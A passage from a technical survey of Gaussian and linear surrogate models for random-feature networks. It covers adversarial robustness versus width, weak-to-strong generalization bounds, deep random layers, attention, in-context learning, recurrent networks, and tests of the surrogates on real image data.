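| t | 98% | 50% |
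| sign(t) | 97% | 49% |
| ReLU | 97% | 89% |
| \|t\| | 57% | 93% |
| cos(t) | 53% | 96% |

Replacing the ReLU with the sign function costs nothing on the digits but reduces accuracy to chance on the Gaussian classes.

### Width and adversarial training

For ordinary test error, the ridge formulas favor very wide networks if the penalty is small. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, found that this can change when an adversary may alter the inputs. They chose the output weights to minimize the worst-case training error

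(1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of (yᵢ − f(xᵢ + δᵢ))²

and measured the test error under the same kind of attack. The target was linear with a coefficient vector of length one, so moving an input by ε can change the target by up to ε, compared with a standard deviation of 1 across inputs.

The usual equivalence does not cover adversarial perturbations of x. The surrogate's noise z is independent of x, so perturbing x changes only the surrogate's linear part, whereas in the network it also changes the nonlinear remainder. Hassani and Javanmard therefore worked out the worst perturbations for the nonlinear network, proved a separate Gaussian equivalence for the robust error, and solved the resulting Gaussian problem with the convex Gaussian min-max theorem.

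In a study with centred ReLU features and n = 3d, the best width for noiseless labels and attacks of size up to 0.5 is finite but larger than n. With attacks of size 1 or more, the trained network does worse at every width than a model that always predicts zero.

More data can make extra width more harmful. In one setting, with ε = 0.1 and at least 100 samples per dimension, the robust error increased with width over the whole range of widths. Simulations with d = 100 and n = 300 closely matched the theory.

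Hassani and Javanmard argue that a robust model need not fit every training label. A narrower network can leave some training error, and its output can change less when its input changes. Other theoretical work has instead concluded that robustness requires more parameters, because a network needs them to fit every label with a smooth function. Hassani and Javanmard's formulas assume random first-layer weights, isotropic Gaussian inputs and a linear target. For trained networks, they cite an earlier experimental study in which wider networks had lower ordinary test error but were often less stable under perturbations.

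### A wide student with a narrow teacher

Width also matters when one network learns from another's outputs. In 2024 Burns and colleagues reported that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can outperform the weaker model, an effect they called weak-to-strong generalization. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyzes this effect in random-feature networks. The teacher has p features and the best possible output weights, so its only source of error is its limited width. The student is infinitely wide and learns from the teacher's outputs by continuous-time gradient descent with early stopping. Both have unlimited data.

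Let ψⱼ be the eigenvalues of the infinitely wide network's kernel, and bⱼ² the share of the target along the j-th eigenfunction, with the shares adding up to 1. The teacher behaves like a ridge regression with an effective penalty ν:

Σⱼ ψⱼ/(ψⱼ + ν) = p and teacher error = Σⱼ bⱼ²·ν/(ψⱼ + ν)

At every stopping time, the student's error satisfies

student error ≥ Σⱼ bⱼ²·(ν/(ψⱼ + ν))² ≥ (teacher error)²

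where the second step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The student can therefore at best square the teacher's error. It reaches this order for ReLU features on a sphere if the target is a pure polynomial component of degree k and the teacher's width grows faster than dᵏ. For a quadratic component and a teacher with d³ features, the teacher's error is of order 1/d and the best student's is of order 1/d².

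These formulas use Gaussian features with the network's full covariance, including the nonlinear terms that a linear surrogate would treat as noise. Oliveira and Paquette assume, but do not prove, that ReLU features give the same errors. Simulations with d = 8, 16 and 28 agreed closely with the formulas, but also used random features. Since the student is infinitely wide, the analysis does not show how wide a real student needs to be.

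Early stopping produces the student's gain over the teacher. The student learns low-degree components first and most of the teacher's mistakes later, so training should stop in between. If the student trains indefinitely, it reproduces the teacher. A single stopping time may not suit every component of a mixed target. The student then still improves on the teacher, but its error may not be as small as the square of the teacher's. If the teacher is too narrow to represent a component of the target, the student cannot recover that component at any stopping time.

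## Building surrogates for deep, attention and recurrent networks

The surrogates described so far replace a single layer of random features. In a network with several random layers, the same replacement works at every layer. Researchers have found related surrogates for attention, the operation that combines the words of a text in a transformer, and for recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another. Some of these surrogates match the original network's test error, but others match only its training error or a covariance matrix. Two models with the same covariance can still have different test errors.

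### Two tanh layers

Take a network with L hidden layers whose weights are random and fixed, so that training adjusts only the output weights. The features of layer ℓ are

φ_ℓ(x) = σ_ℓ(W_ℓφ_{ℓ−1}(x)), with φ₀(x) = x

The entries of W_ℓ are independent Gaussian variables, and their variance is one over the width of the layer below. Each layer then needs constants for the variance r_ℓ of its own arguments. Schröder, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning*, compute them with a recursion. It starts from r₁ = 1 for inputs of unit variance. With g a Gaussian variable of mean zero and variance r_ℓ,

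b_ℓ = E[gσ_ℓ(g)]/r_ℓ, s_ℓ² = E[σ_ℓ(g)²] − r_ℓb_ℓ², r_{ℓ+1} = E[σ_ℓ(g)²]

The recursion assumes that E[σ_ℓ(g)] = 0, which holds for tanh. The surrogate for layer ℓ is b_ℓW_ℓφ_{ℓ−1} + s_ℓz_ℓ, where z_ℓ is noise drawn independently for each layer.

For tanh, the first layer has b₁ = 0.606 and s₁² = 0.027, as before. Its outputs have variance 0.394, so the second layer works on a narrower range, where tanh is straighter. There b₂ = 0.764 and s₂² = 0.007. Substituting the first surrogate into the second gives

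φ₂(x) → b₂b₁W₂W₁x + b₂s₁W₂z₁ + s₂z₂

The three terms have variances of 0.2139, 0.0160 and 0.0066 per feature, so the term linear in the input still accounts for 90% of the variance. In general, the linear share after L layers is the product of the individual layers' linear shares, each equal to r_ℓb_ℓ²/r_{ℓ+1}.

The result depends on whether the network rescales its features between layers. The last column below is for networks that rescale every layer's output to variance one.

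| Layer | Variance of arguments | Slope b | New noise s² | Linear share so far | Linear share with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.606 | 0.027 | 93% | 93% |
| 2 | 0.394 | 0.764 | 0.007 | 90% | 87% |
| 3 | 0.236 | 0.833 | 0.002 | 89% | 81% |

After ten layers, the linear share is about 87% without rescaling and 49% with rescaling. A centred ReLU loses 27% of the remaining linear share at every layer, regardless of scale, so about 5% is left after ten layers.

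### Conjugate and tangent kernels

For infinitely wide layers, the kernel matrix of the last hidden layer is called the conjugate kernel. Its entry for inputs xᵢ and xⱼ is the average of φ_L(xᵢ)ᵀφ_L(xⱼ) over the random weights, divided by the layer's width. Liao and Mahoney linearize it for inputs on the unit sphere and activations with mean zero and variance one. Their replacement for layer ℓ is

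K̃_ℓ = α_ℓ²XXᵀ + (β_ℓ²/d)11ᵀ + (1 − α_ℓ²)I

The coefficients start at α₀ = 1 and β₀ = 0 and follow

α_ℓ = μ1α_{ℓ−1} and β_ℓ² = μ1²β_{ℓ−1}² + μ2²α_{ℓ−1}⁴

where μ1 and μ2 are the Hermite coefficients of layer ℓ's activation. The recursion comes from applying the single-layer linearization at each layer in turn, with the off-diagonal entries of one layer's kernel as the correlations for the next.

Since μ1 is at most 1, the linear part shrinks with depth, which Liao and Mahoney call the curse of depth. They state that if μ1 < 1 in every layer, the kernel tends to the identity matrix, which contains no information about the inputs. Strictly, the product of the coefficients across layers must also go to zero. The tanh network without rescaling is a counterexample to the claim as stated. Dividing each layer's output by its standard deviation puts the network into the form of the theorem, but its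 coefficients then approach 1 fast enough that the linear share levels off near 85%. The collapse also depends on random weights and unstructured inputs. For mixtures of Gaussian classes, Liao and Mahoney cite work by Gu and colleagues in which deeper networks with suitable activations separate the classes better than shallow ones.

The theorem matches the kernel matrix in operator norm. Applying it to the training and test inputs together also covers the kernel between them, which gives the squared test error of an infinitely wide network with a fixed ridge penalty.

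The matrix T_L of the neural tangent kernel, which describes lazy training of all layers, follows a recursion of its own:

T_ℓ = K_ℓ + T_{ℓ−1} ∘ K′_ℓ, with T₀ = XXᵀ

where ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and K′_ℓ is the conjugate kernel with the derivative of σ_ℓ in place of σ_ℓ. Under gradient descent in continuous time with learning rate η, the network's outputs on the training inputs at time t are

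f(t) = exp(−ηtT_L)f(0) + (I − exp(−ηtT_L))y

Liao and Mahoney suggest linearizing this kernel too, but leave the calculation to future work. The leading term follows from the off-diagonal entries of K′_ℓ, which are close to μ1². Each layer therefore adds one more copy of the conjugate kernel's linear part, so the coefficient of XXᵀ in T_L is (L + 1)α_L². The diagonal grows at least as fast as this coefficient, so the tangent kernel is no more linear than the conjugate kernel.

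### Test errors of deep random features

At finite width, Schröder and colleagues proved that the replacement works when n, d and all the widths grow in proportion. They treat layer ℓ as a random-feature model whose inputs are the features of layer ℓ − 1, and replace its kernel with b_ℓ² times the Gram matrix of layer ℓ − 1 plus s_ℓ²I. The resolvent of layer ℓ then becomes a multiple of the resolvent of layer ℓ − 1, with the penalty rescaled and then increased by s_ℓ²/b_ℓ², the same built-in penalty as in a single-layer network. Repeating this step expresses the resolvent in terms of the raw inputs.

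When the labels are a noisy linear function of the learner's own last-layer features, the test error of ridge regression equals that of ridge regression on Gaussian features with the same covariance. This result requires activations with bounded slope and mean zero at their own scale. The error in the resolvent approximation is at most of order 1/√n for a fixed penalty λ, but the bound grows like λ⁻⁹ as λ shrinks, so it does not cover interpolation. Schröder and colleagues mention that Bosch and colleagues independently proved universality for targets of this kind with Lindeberg's method.

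The same paper makes two conjectures. The first is that Gaussian equivalence also holds for any convex loss and for labels from a different deep random network. The second is that one can replace the feature covariance Ω_ℓ by the surrogate's covariance, which satisfies

Ω_ℓ = b_ℓ²W_ℓΩ_{ℓ−1}W_ℓᵀ + s_ℓ²I

A heuristic calculation supports this recursion. Schröder and colleagues tested both conjectures on networks with two hidden layers, using ridge regression at d = 500 and logistic regression at d = 1,200. The simulated test errors agreed closely with the predictions, including for targets that were two-layer networks with sign activations.

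Schröder, Dmitriev and colleagues proved the first conjecture for ridge regression in *Asymptotics of Learning with Deep Structured (Random) Features* (2024). Their theorem allows the learner and the target to have different feature maps, but the labels must be a linear function of the target's features plus noise. Both feature maps must have mean zero, and it is then enough that they have bounded slope and that the inputs are Gaussian. The limiting test error depends on the covariance matrix of the learner's features, that of the target's features, and the cross-covariance matrix between the two. When n, p and the number of target features are in proportion, the formula for this error is accurate to order 1/√n.

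The weights can be any fixed matrices with bounded operator norm, so the theorem covers weights with correlated entries. The 2024 paper also derives a closed formula for the feature covariance when the weights are Gaussian, and the covariance of one layer's weights may depend on the weights of earlier layers. The weights of trained networks are also structured, but they depend on the training data. Neither paper proves equivalence for the logistic or hinge loss.

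### How depth moves the error peaks

The noise in the surrogate explains how depth affects double descent. With L layers, the surrogate's features are a linear image of the d-dimensional input plus noise that fills all p dimensions. As the sample size n grows at fixed width, the test error can therefore peak twice, first at n = d, where the linear part alone has just enough dimensions to fit the labels, and again at n = p, the usual interpolation threshold. More noise lowers the peak at n = d by acting as regularization, but raises the peak at n = p.

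Schröder and colleagues showed this using learners with one to six layers of width 4d and a penalty of 0.001. With tanh, extra layers raised the peak at n = d and lowered the one at n = 4d. With a linear function of slope 1.1, clipped where its argument reaches ±2, extra layers had the opposite effect. They explain this by saying that the total noise falls with depth for tanh and rises for the clipped function. The total does fall for tanh, from 0.027 after one layer to 0.018 after three, but its share of the features' variance rises from 7% to 11%, so the amount of noise is probably not the whole explanation. Multiplying several random matrices also spreads out the eigenvalues of the linear part.

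### Nonlinear attention

An attention layer receives a sequence of tokens, vectors that stand for pieces of text, and replaces each one with a weighted combination of all of them. The weights depend on how similar the tokens are. Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interpolation Error of Nonlinear Attention versus Linear Regression*, studied one such layer with fixed weights. Their n tokens contain a common signal direction μ:

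xᵢ = yᵢμ + zᵢ

where yᵢ is the token's label and zᵢ is noise with independent entries. The matrix of attention weights is

K = f(X(I + w_K w_Qᵀ)Xᵀ/√d)/√d

with f acting on each entry. The vectors w_K and w_Q (the key and query weights) can point along the signal or away from it. Standard transformers use a softmax, which normalizes the weights, instead of an entrywise function. In this setting, a truncated exponential gives the same output in the limit, up to a scaling factor.

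A ridge regression then fits the labels yᵢ using the layer's outputs. The theorem predicts the interpolation error, which is the mean squared error on the labels used in the regression. This is a training error, so a low value does not imply good predictions on new tokens.

As in the earlier kernel results, a Hermite expansion simplifies K. Up to an error of order 1/√n in operator norm, K is the kernel matrix of the pure noise plus a matrix of rank at most three that contains the signal. This low-rank matrix depends on f only through its linear coefficient μ1. The limiting interpolation error depends on f through μ1 and the total variance of f. It also depends on the ratio d/n, the penalty, and the inner products between the signal and the two weight vectors.

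The comparison is with ridge regression on the raw tokens. For d < n, labels of variance one and a vanishing penalty, its interpolation error is

(1 − d/n)/(1 + ‖μ‖²)

which is 0.375 for d = 512, n = 2,048 and a signal of length one. Without a signal and with w_K = w_Q = 0, tanh attention had a higher interpolation error than linear regression. In that case the labels have nothing to do with the tokens, and a lower error would only mean that the model had memorized more noise. With a signal, and with both weight vectors equal to μ, the two curves were visually indistinguishable at a penalty of 0.01. At a penalty of 1, attention had the lower error for some signal strengths. Weights perpendicular to the signal gave clearly higher errors than aligned ones.

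Liao and colleagues also mixed a linear and a cubic Hermite polynomial to vary μ1 while keeping the total variance of f close to one. The interpolation error fell steadily as μ1 rose. With f = cos, for which μ1 = 0, a larger dimension or a stronger signal did little to reduce the error. The theorem requires μ1 ≠ 0 and μ0 = μ2 = 0, so it does not cover the cosine, and this finding rests mainly on the simulations. The error followed the same trends with key and query weights from the language model GPT-2, though the inputs were still random tokens without a signal.

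### In-context learning

A transformer can often pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This ability is called in-context learning. Theorists study it with prompts that contain ℓ examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) of an unknown function and one new input x_new, whose label the model has to predict. In *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?*, Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026) take labels from a single-index target, yᵢ = f(⟨w, xᵢ⟩) + εᵢ, where the direction w differs between tasks and ε has variance ρ. Their model is linear attention, which has no softmax or other nonlinear function f inside the attention weights. In simplified form it multiplies each entry of the matrix

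H = x_new · [(d/ℓ) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ, (1/ℓ) Σᵢ yᵢ²]

by a trained parameter and adds up the results. The first d columns of H contain an estimate of w from the prompt. There are about d² parameters, so the number n of training prompts grows like d², while the prompt length and the number of distinct training tasks grow like d.

Let c₀, c₁, c₂, … be the Hermite coefficients of the target f. For a vanishing ridge penalty, Letey and colleagues find that the test error on new prompts is the same as for a linear target with slope c₁ and label noise of variance

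ρ_eff = ρ + c₀² + c₂² + c₃² + …

The model uses only the linear part of the target, and the rest of the target acts as noise, as with a random-feature model in the proportional regime. Here the equivalence is between targets rather than networks, and the equivalent target gives the same test error.

Even with unlimited prompts, examples and tasks, the error cannot fall below ρ_eff. For a tanh target with ρ = 0.1, this floor is 0.127. For a ReLU target it is 0.35, and nearly half of that comes from the mean c₀, because the model's prediction is proportional to x_new and cannot include a constant. If c₁ = 0, the model learns nothing, and its error is

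ρ_eff/(1 − τ) for τ < 1, and ρ_eff·τ/(τ − 1) for τ > 1, where τ = n/d²

Longer prompts and more varied tasks make no difference in this case.

The derivation is partly heuristic, since it treats ⟨w, x⟩ as exactly standard Gaussian and relies on earlier formulas for linear targets. In simulations with d = 64, ℓ = 2d and 2d training tasks, the error for a sine target matched that of a linear target with more noise. (After dividing the labels by c₁, the formula gives a noise variance of ρ_eff/c₁². The paper's text prints a value that is larger by exactly 1, apparently by mistake.)

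A transformer also has ordinary network layers after its attention layers, and these can use more of the target. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Asymptotic Study of In-Context Learning with Random Transformers through Equivalent Models*, passed the entries of H through m random features with activation σ and trained only the output weights. Both m and n grow like d². Their theorem states that the test error on new prompts does not change if a polynomial with added noise replaces the activation:

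σ(t) → μ0 + μ1t + μ2h₂(t) + … + μ_r h_r(t) + noise

This surrogate is polynomial, not linear. The theorem does not give the required degree r, although a small r was enough in the simulations. The paper omits the proof and refers to a similar one for two-layer networks, so the simulations are the main evidence for transformers.

In simulations with d = 80, averaged over 20 runs, the errors of the two models matched. For a ReLU target, a ReLU layer gave a lower error than linear attention alone at every sample size, while a tanh layer helped little or not at all. For a tanh target, the extra layer helped only slightly. The ReLU layer had a clear advantage only with prompts of at least about d examples. As the width varied, the test error peaked near m = n, and a larger penalty flattened the peak.

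### Recurrent networks

In a recurrent network, the units drive one another continuously. A standard model in theoretical neuroscience has N units with internal states xᵢ(t) and activities φᵢ(t) = f(xᵢ(t)), which follow

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼφⱼ

The couplings Jᵢⱼ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance g²/N, and f is an odd, S-shaped function with slope 1 at zero. When the coupling strength g is above 1, the activity is chaotic even without external input.

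Neuroscientists often summarize such activity by its covariance matrix, whose entry Cᵢⱼ(τ) is the time average of φᵢ(t + τ)φⱼ(t). For a linear network driven by noise, this matrix has an exact formula. In 2025 Shen and Hu proposed that the formula also holds for large nonlinear networks if one chooses the linear network's response and noise correctly. They supported this with simulations and later a heuristic argument. *Linear equivalence of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (Clark, 2026) gave a fuller derivation that covers many kinds of units. Clark reports that Wakhloo used diagrammatic methods to derive the result for the model above at about the same time.

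The formula uses the Fourier transform C(ω) of the covariance matrix, which splits the activity into frequencies ω:

C(ω) ≈ D(ω)·M(ω)M(ω)†, where M(ω) = (I − S(ω)J)⁻¹ and D(ω) = (1 − g²|S(ω)|²)·C⋆(ω)

The dagger denotes the conjugate transpose. C⋆(ω) is the power spectrum of a typical unit, found by solving an equation for a single unit with Gaussian input. S(ω) is the average response of a unit to a small change in its input. In the model above, S(ω) = E[f′(x)]/(1 + iω), and the average slope E[f′(x)] corresponds to μ1 = E[σ′(G)] in a feedforward network. D(ω) is the spectrum of the added noise and corresponds to μ⋆². The original network may have no noise, since the nonlinear parts of its units' chaotic activity play the same role.

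To derive the formula, Clark splits each unit's activity into an average linear response to input from the other units and a residual Δᵢ. This split is exact and gives C(ω) = M(ω)C^Δ(ω)M(ω)†, where C^Δ is the covariance matrix of the residuals. To show that the residuals of different units are almost uncorrelated, Clark removes two units from the network and calculates the input they would receive from the others, which is jointly Gaussian to leading order. He then puts the two units back and traces their influence through the network and back to themselves.

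This feedback makes the joint distribution of the two inputs non-Gaussian, and the effect is as large as the covariance between two units, about 1/√N. But in the covariance of the residuals, every feedback term contains a factor that averages to nearly zero, so that covariance is only of order 1/N. The derivation assumes independent couplings and statistically steady activity, and it takes the order of certain limits for granted, so it is not a full proof.

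The off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix have size 1/√N, and the formula's error on them is typically of order 1/N, so the relative error shrinks like 1/√N. The diagonal entries have size 1 and errors of order 1/√N. These bounds imply that the formula and the true matrix have the same limiting distribution of eigenvalues. A few individual eigenvalues may still differ, because the operator norm of the difference may stay of order 1.

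Clark tested the formula at g = 2.5 on networks of N = 100 to 10,000 units with no external input. For networks of about 460 units or more, the typical off-diagonal error scaled as N to a power between −0.90 and −0.96, where the predicted power was −1. The relative error scaled with a power between −0.39 and −0.44, where the prediction was −0.5, so a network ten times as large had a relative error about 2.5 times smaller. Clark attributes the slower decline to the matching linear network being close to instability, since its effective coupling was 0.96 and the limit is 1. Adding external noise lowered this coupling to 0.79 and brought the powers to −0.99 and −0.49.

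The formula matches only a covariance matrix, and no part of the network is trained. Reservoir computing keeps the recurrent couplings fixed and trains a linear readout of the activities. The readout's test error also depends on the covariance between the activities and the target and, when data is limited, on how the sample covariances fluctuate. Predicting that error would require a result like Hu and Lu's for recurrent activity, which Clark doesn't claim. But he shows that, for distinct units, averages of products of four or more activities reduce to products of covariances at leading order, as they would for Gaussian variables.

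The formula above assumes that every unit's activity averages to zero over time. When the averages are not zero, units with different average inputs respond differently, so Clark gives each unit its own response and noise level. He tested this version at g = 20 with up to 8,000 units, in networks with nonnegative activities, networks whose couplings change with activity, and an ecological model of competing species. The off-diagonal error fell as a power law, with exponents between −0.90 and −1.02.

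## Testing the surrogate on real data before relying on it

Most of the theorems so far assume inputs with independent Gaussian coordinates or inputs spread evenly over a sphere. In images and recordings, however, the coordinates are strongly correlated, a few directions carry much of the variance, and the labels may depend on those directions. Anyone predicting errors on such data has to decide how much of this structure to keep in the calculation, and can then check that choice with a few experiments that take little compute.

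### How much of the data to keep

| Option | What the user supplies | What the calculation ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic inputs | μ0, μ1, μ⋆, the ratios n/d and p/d, the penalty, and the signal and noise variances | Correlations between inputs, and which directions the target uses |
| Gaussian features with the measured covariance | The covariance of the features, and their covariance with the label | Everything beyond means and covariances |
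| Exact kernel | The actual inputs and labels, and a formula for the activation's kernel | Only the particular draw of the first-layer weights |

The isotropic option is the simplest linear surrogate, and its error formulas come from Mei and Montanari. The other two options preserve more of the data's structure but require more data, and they don't have to assume that the activation's nonlinear part is noise.

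### Measured covariances

Suppose the features and labels have mean zero. Let ℓᵢ be the eigenvalues of the feature covariance matrix, bᵢ the coefficient of the best linear predictor along the i-th eigenvector, and τ² the label variance that this predictor leaves unexplained. For ridge regression on Gaussian features with these moments, the test error depends on an effective penalty κ, the positive solution of

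λ/κ + (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ/(κ + ℓᵢ) = 1

With κ′ for the derivative of κ with respect to λ, the test error against the noisy labels is

κ′·[κ² Σᵢ ℓᵢbᵢ²/(κ + ℓᵢ)² + τ²]

*More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the noiseless version and shows that label noise can be treated as one more feature, which adds the τ² term.

The isotropic option can miss large differences in error between problems with the same ratio p/n. With 1,000 features, 200 samples, no label noise and a vanishing penalty, the predicted error is 80% of the target's variance if all eigenvalues are equal. If instead 100 eigenvalues equal 1 and the other 900 equal 0.01, then κ = 0.074 and κ′ = 1.99. The predicted error is then 1% of the target's variance if the target lies in the 100 strong directions, and 154% if it lies in the 900 weak ones.

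In *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021) proved formulas of this kind for Gaussian features and general convex losses, then applied them to real images. They estimated the covariances from all 70,000 images in a dataset and predicted the errors of models trained on smaller subsamples. For ridge regression, the formulas depend on the labels only through the mean squared label and the average of label times features, so using them doesn't require guessing the rule behind the labels.

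One test compared predicted and simulated ridge errors on MNIST, where the task was to tell odd digits from even ones. It covered raw pixels, 1,953 random features, the same number of features from a fixed wavelet-based transform, and the infinite-width kernel of the random features. The predicted errors followed the simulated ones, including the position of the interpolation peak. A second test on Fashion-MNIST used 2,352 features from a three-layer ReLU network at several stages of its training, and the agreement was again close. After 200 passes through the data, the covariance matrix of these features had a rank of only 380. With a tiny penalty, the peak depends on this rank rather than on the number of features, so the isotropic formula would put it in the wrong place.

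These experiments were favorable to the Gaussian model in one respect, because the covariances were computed from all the images, including those used for testing, and the Fashion-MNIST network had trained on the full dataset. They show that the model gives the right squared error when its moments are known. Predicting that error from a small sample is harder. Even 70,000 images do not determine 2,352 × 2,352 covariances exactly. If the true covariance were the identity, whose eigenvalues are all 1, the estimated eigenvalues would still range from 0.67 to 1.40.

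The agreement also weakened as n approached the size of the full dataset. In the Gaussian model, the labels are an exact linear function of some set of features, so a learner that can represent this function eventually reaches zero error, whereas the error on the real images stays above zero.

### Why squared error is easier to predict than classification error

The squared error of ridge regression depends on the data only through covariances, which behave similarly across a wide class of distributions. Loureiro and colleagues found that the Gaussian model's predictions stopped matching real data outside this setting. On the same Fashion-MNIST features, the model clearly mispredicted the share of misclassified images.

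A hypothetical example shows how this happens. Suppose the labels are ±1, equally often, and the score in each class is Gaussian with mean ±0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. The mean squared error is 0.20, and 2.3% of inputs are misclassified. If we replace the label with a Gaussian variable that has the same variance and covariance with the score, the squared error is still 0.20, but the formula (1/π) arccos(correlation) from the section on classification gives an error rate of 14.8%. Both models have the same second moments, but the original score has two peaks and rarely falls near zero.

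The theory also failed with a different training loss. For logistic regression separating animals from other objects in grayscale CIFAR-10 photographs, the predicted learning curve did not match the real one. The histogram of scores at n = 2,048 also differed from the prediction, especially in the tails. The theory worked on artificial images from a generative network trained on CIFAR-10, but another neural network had labeled those images, so the comparison does not show whether the photographs or their labels caused the failure.

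### Estimating the test error from the training set

A covariance matrix is hard to estimate when there are more features than samples. Wei and colleagues avoided the problem with generalized cross-validation (GCV), a formula that Craven and Wahba introduced in 1978. Let ℓ̂ᵢ be the n eigenvalues of ΦΦᵀ/n. Then

test error ≈ training error / [(1/n) Σᵢ λ/(λ + ℓ̂ᵢ)]²

If the average in the brackets is 0.2, for example, the estimated test error is 25 times the training error. With squared loss, training on an example shrinks its residual by a factor of 1 + V, as described in the section on classification. The formula reverses this shrinkage, because the average in the brackets estimates 1/(1 + V), which equals λ/κ.

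They tested GCV on the gradient features that define the neural tangent kernels of residual networks, a standard type of image classifier. Most of the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and one had random weights. Ridge regression on these features is a realistic method, since it misclassified 19.0% of CIFAR-100 test images, compared with 15.9% after training the whole network. Across datasets, sample sizes and penalties, more than 90% of the predicted squared errors were within 0.09 of the true values, in both absolute and relative terms.

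The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual test error. The spectrum-only method uses the sample eigenvalues but assumes the target has no preferred direction. The last column uses the norm of the trained weights divided by √n, a quantity that often appears in theoretical error bounds.

| Dataset and network | GCV | Spectrum only | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, random ResNet-18 | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 |
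| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-18 | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained ResNet-34 | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 |
| Flowers-102, pretrained ResNet-50 | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 |
| Food-101, pretrained ResNet-101 | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 |

The spectrum-only method did worse even though Wei and colleagues fitted its two free parameters to the true errors. It leaves out the alignment between the target and the eigenvectors, which made the difference between 1% and 154% in the example above. Pretraining also helped by improving alignment. On CIFAR-100, the eigenvalues of the pretrained features decayed more slowly than those of random ones, which by itself would raise the error, but the target was much better aligned with the leading eigenvectors. As a result, ten times as much data lowered the error by about 25% with pretrained features, compared with only 3% with random ones.

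GCV does not assume Gaussian features. The proof requires that the sample covariance Ĉ and the true covariance C satisfy

λ(Ĉ + λI)⁻¹ ≈ κ(C + κI)⁻¹

in a suitable sense, as they do for Gaussian features. The success of GCV is therefore evidence that ridge regression on real network features has about the same squared error as on Gaussian features with the same covariance. It says nothing about whether the three constants μ0, μ1 and μ⋆ would reproduce that covariance. GCV also needs a fitted model at the sample size in question, whereas a surrogate can predict errors at sizes that nobody has tried. The proven error bound grows like 1/(λ√n), and the predictions were slightly less accurate when nλ was small.

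### The exact kernel

For a random-feature network, a user can avoid assumptions about the inputs by holding the data fixed and averaging over the random weights, as Louart, Liao and Couillet (2017) did in *A Random Matrix Approach to Neural Networks*. The activation σ then enters through the kernel E_w[σ(⟨w, x⟩)σ(⟨w, x′⟩)], where the entries of w are standard Gaussian. This kernel has a closed form for many activations.

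| Activation | Kernel |
|---|---|
| ReLU | ‖x‖‖x′‖·[ρ arccos(−ρ) + √(1 − ρ²)]/(2π) |
| \|t\| | 2‖x‖‖x′‖·[ρ arcsin(ρ) + √(1 − ρ²)]/π |
| sign(t) | (2/π) arcsin(ρ) |
| erf(t) | (2/π) arcsin(2⟨x, x′⟩/√((1 + 2‖x‖²)(1 + 2‖x′‖²))) |
| cos(t) | exp(−(‖x‖² + ‖x′‖²)/2)·cosh(⟨x, x′⟩) |

Let K be the kernel matrix of the n training inputs. The next step is to find the positive number δ that satisfies

δ = tr(KQ)/n, where Q = (K̂ + λI)⁻¹ and K̂ = (p/n)·K/(1 + δ)

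Let y′ hold the labels of n′ test inputs. Write K̂₁ for the matrix of kernel values between training and test inputs, and K̂₂ for the matrix among the test inputs, both multiplied by the same factor (p/n)/(1 + δ). The predicted test error is

‖y′ − K̂₁ᵀQy‖²/n′ + yᵀQK̂Qy/(p − tr(K̂QK̂Q)) · tr(K̂₂ − K̂₁ᵀQ(I + λQ)K̂₁)/n′

The two terms are a kernel ridge error and the variance from the random weights, as in the test-error formula that Latourelle-Vigeant and Paquette later proved. As p grows with the data fixed, the variance vanishes and the choice of λ matters less. Louart and colleagues proved their formula for the training error but only conjectured the one for the test error.

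Louart and colleagues tested both formulas on MNIST images of sevens and nines, using 1,024 training images, 1,024 test images and 512 random features. For three activations that met the theorem's conditions, the predicted training and test errors matched averages over 100 draws of the weights across a range of penalties. The match was slightly worse for activations with jumps or unbounded slopes, which the theorem excludes. The calculation was 100 to 500 times faster than the simulations, so it is also practical for choosing λ.

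Liao and Mahoney used the same formulas for ReLU networks on MNIST digits 1 and 2, again with 1,024 training and 1,024 test images. They plotted predicted errors alongside averages over 30 runs for a range of widths, at penalties of 0.1 and 0.00001, but did not quantify the gap between them. The predictions use the images' exact kernel K rather than the linearized kernel K̃, so the experiment supports the random matrix calculation but not the linear surrogate. A direct test would replace K with K̃ in the formula and compare the two predictions, which requires no training.

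The average over w must use the distribution the network's weights are drawn from. Louart and colleagues showed this with the activation 1 − t²/2 and two Gaussian classes that differ only in the variances of their coordinates. With standard Gaussian weights, the test error fell below 1, the error from always predicting zero. With weights of plus or minus one, which have the same mean and variance, it stayed above 1 at every penalty. Tiomoko Ali and colleagues found no such dependence on the weight distribution in the limit they studied.

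### Three kinds of universality

Papers that compare real and Gaussian data use "universality" for several claims. Yaakoubi and colleagues distinguish three for a linear model trained on vectors x. The definitions apply to a random-feature network when x is the feature vector.

- Performance universality: errors stay the same in the limit when Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance replace the data.
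- Score universality: the trained model's score on a fresh input has a Gaussian distribution in the limit.
- Minimizer universality: the vector of trained weights, which varies from one training set to another, is Gaussian in the limit.

Someone who only wants to predict errors needs performance universality. It can hold without score universality if the loss is squared, as in the regression on two-humped inputs mentioned in the section on classification. That experiment had 30 independent inputs, 50 samples, a linear target with noise, and the loss

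(1 − η)(y − s)² + η|y − s|

The Gaussian prediction was right only at η = 0. The experiment is small, and the absolute error has a kink, which the paper's theorems exclude, so the experiment illustrates the theory rather than testing it.

Wen and colleagues saw the same pattern with random ReLU features at d = 50 and n = 1,250. For a label that depended on one direction of the input, the Gaussian prediction was correct only when both training and testing used squared error.

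### The score as a projection plus noise

To explain when the score is Gaussian, Yaakoubi and colleagues split the trained weights into their average over training sets, ā, and a fluctuation. On a fresh input, the score is then approximately

⟨ā, x⟩ + αz

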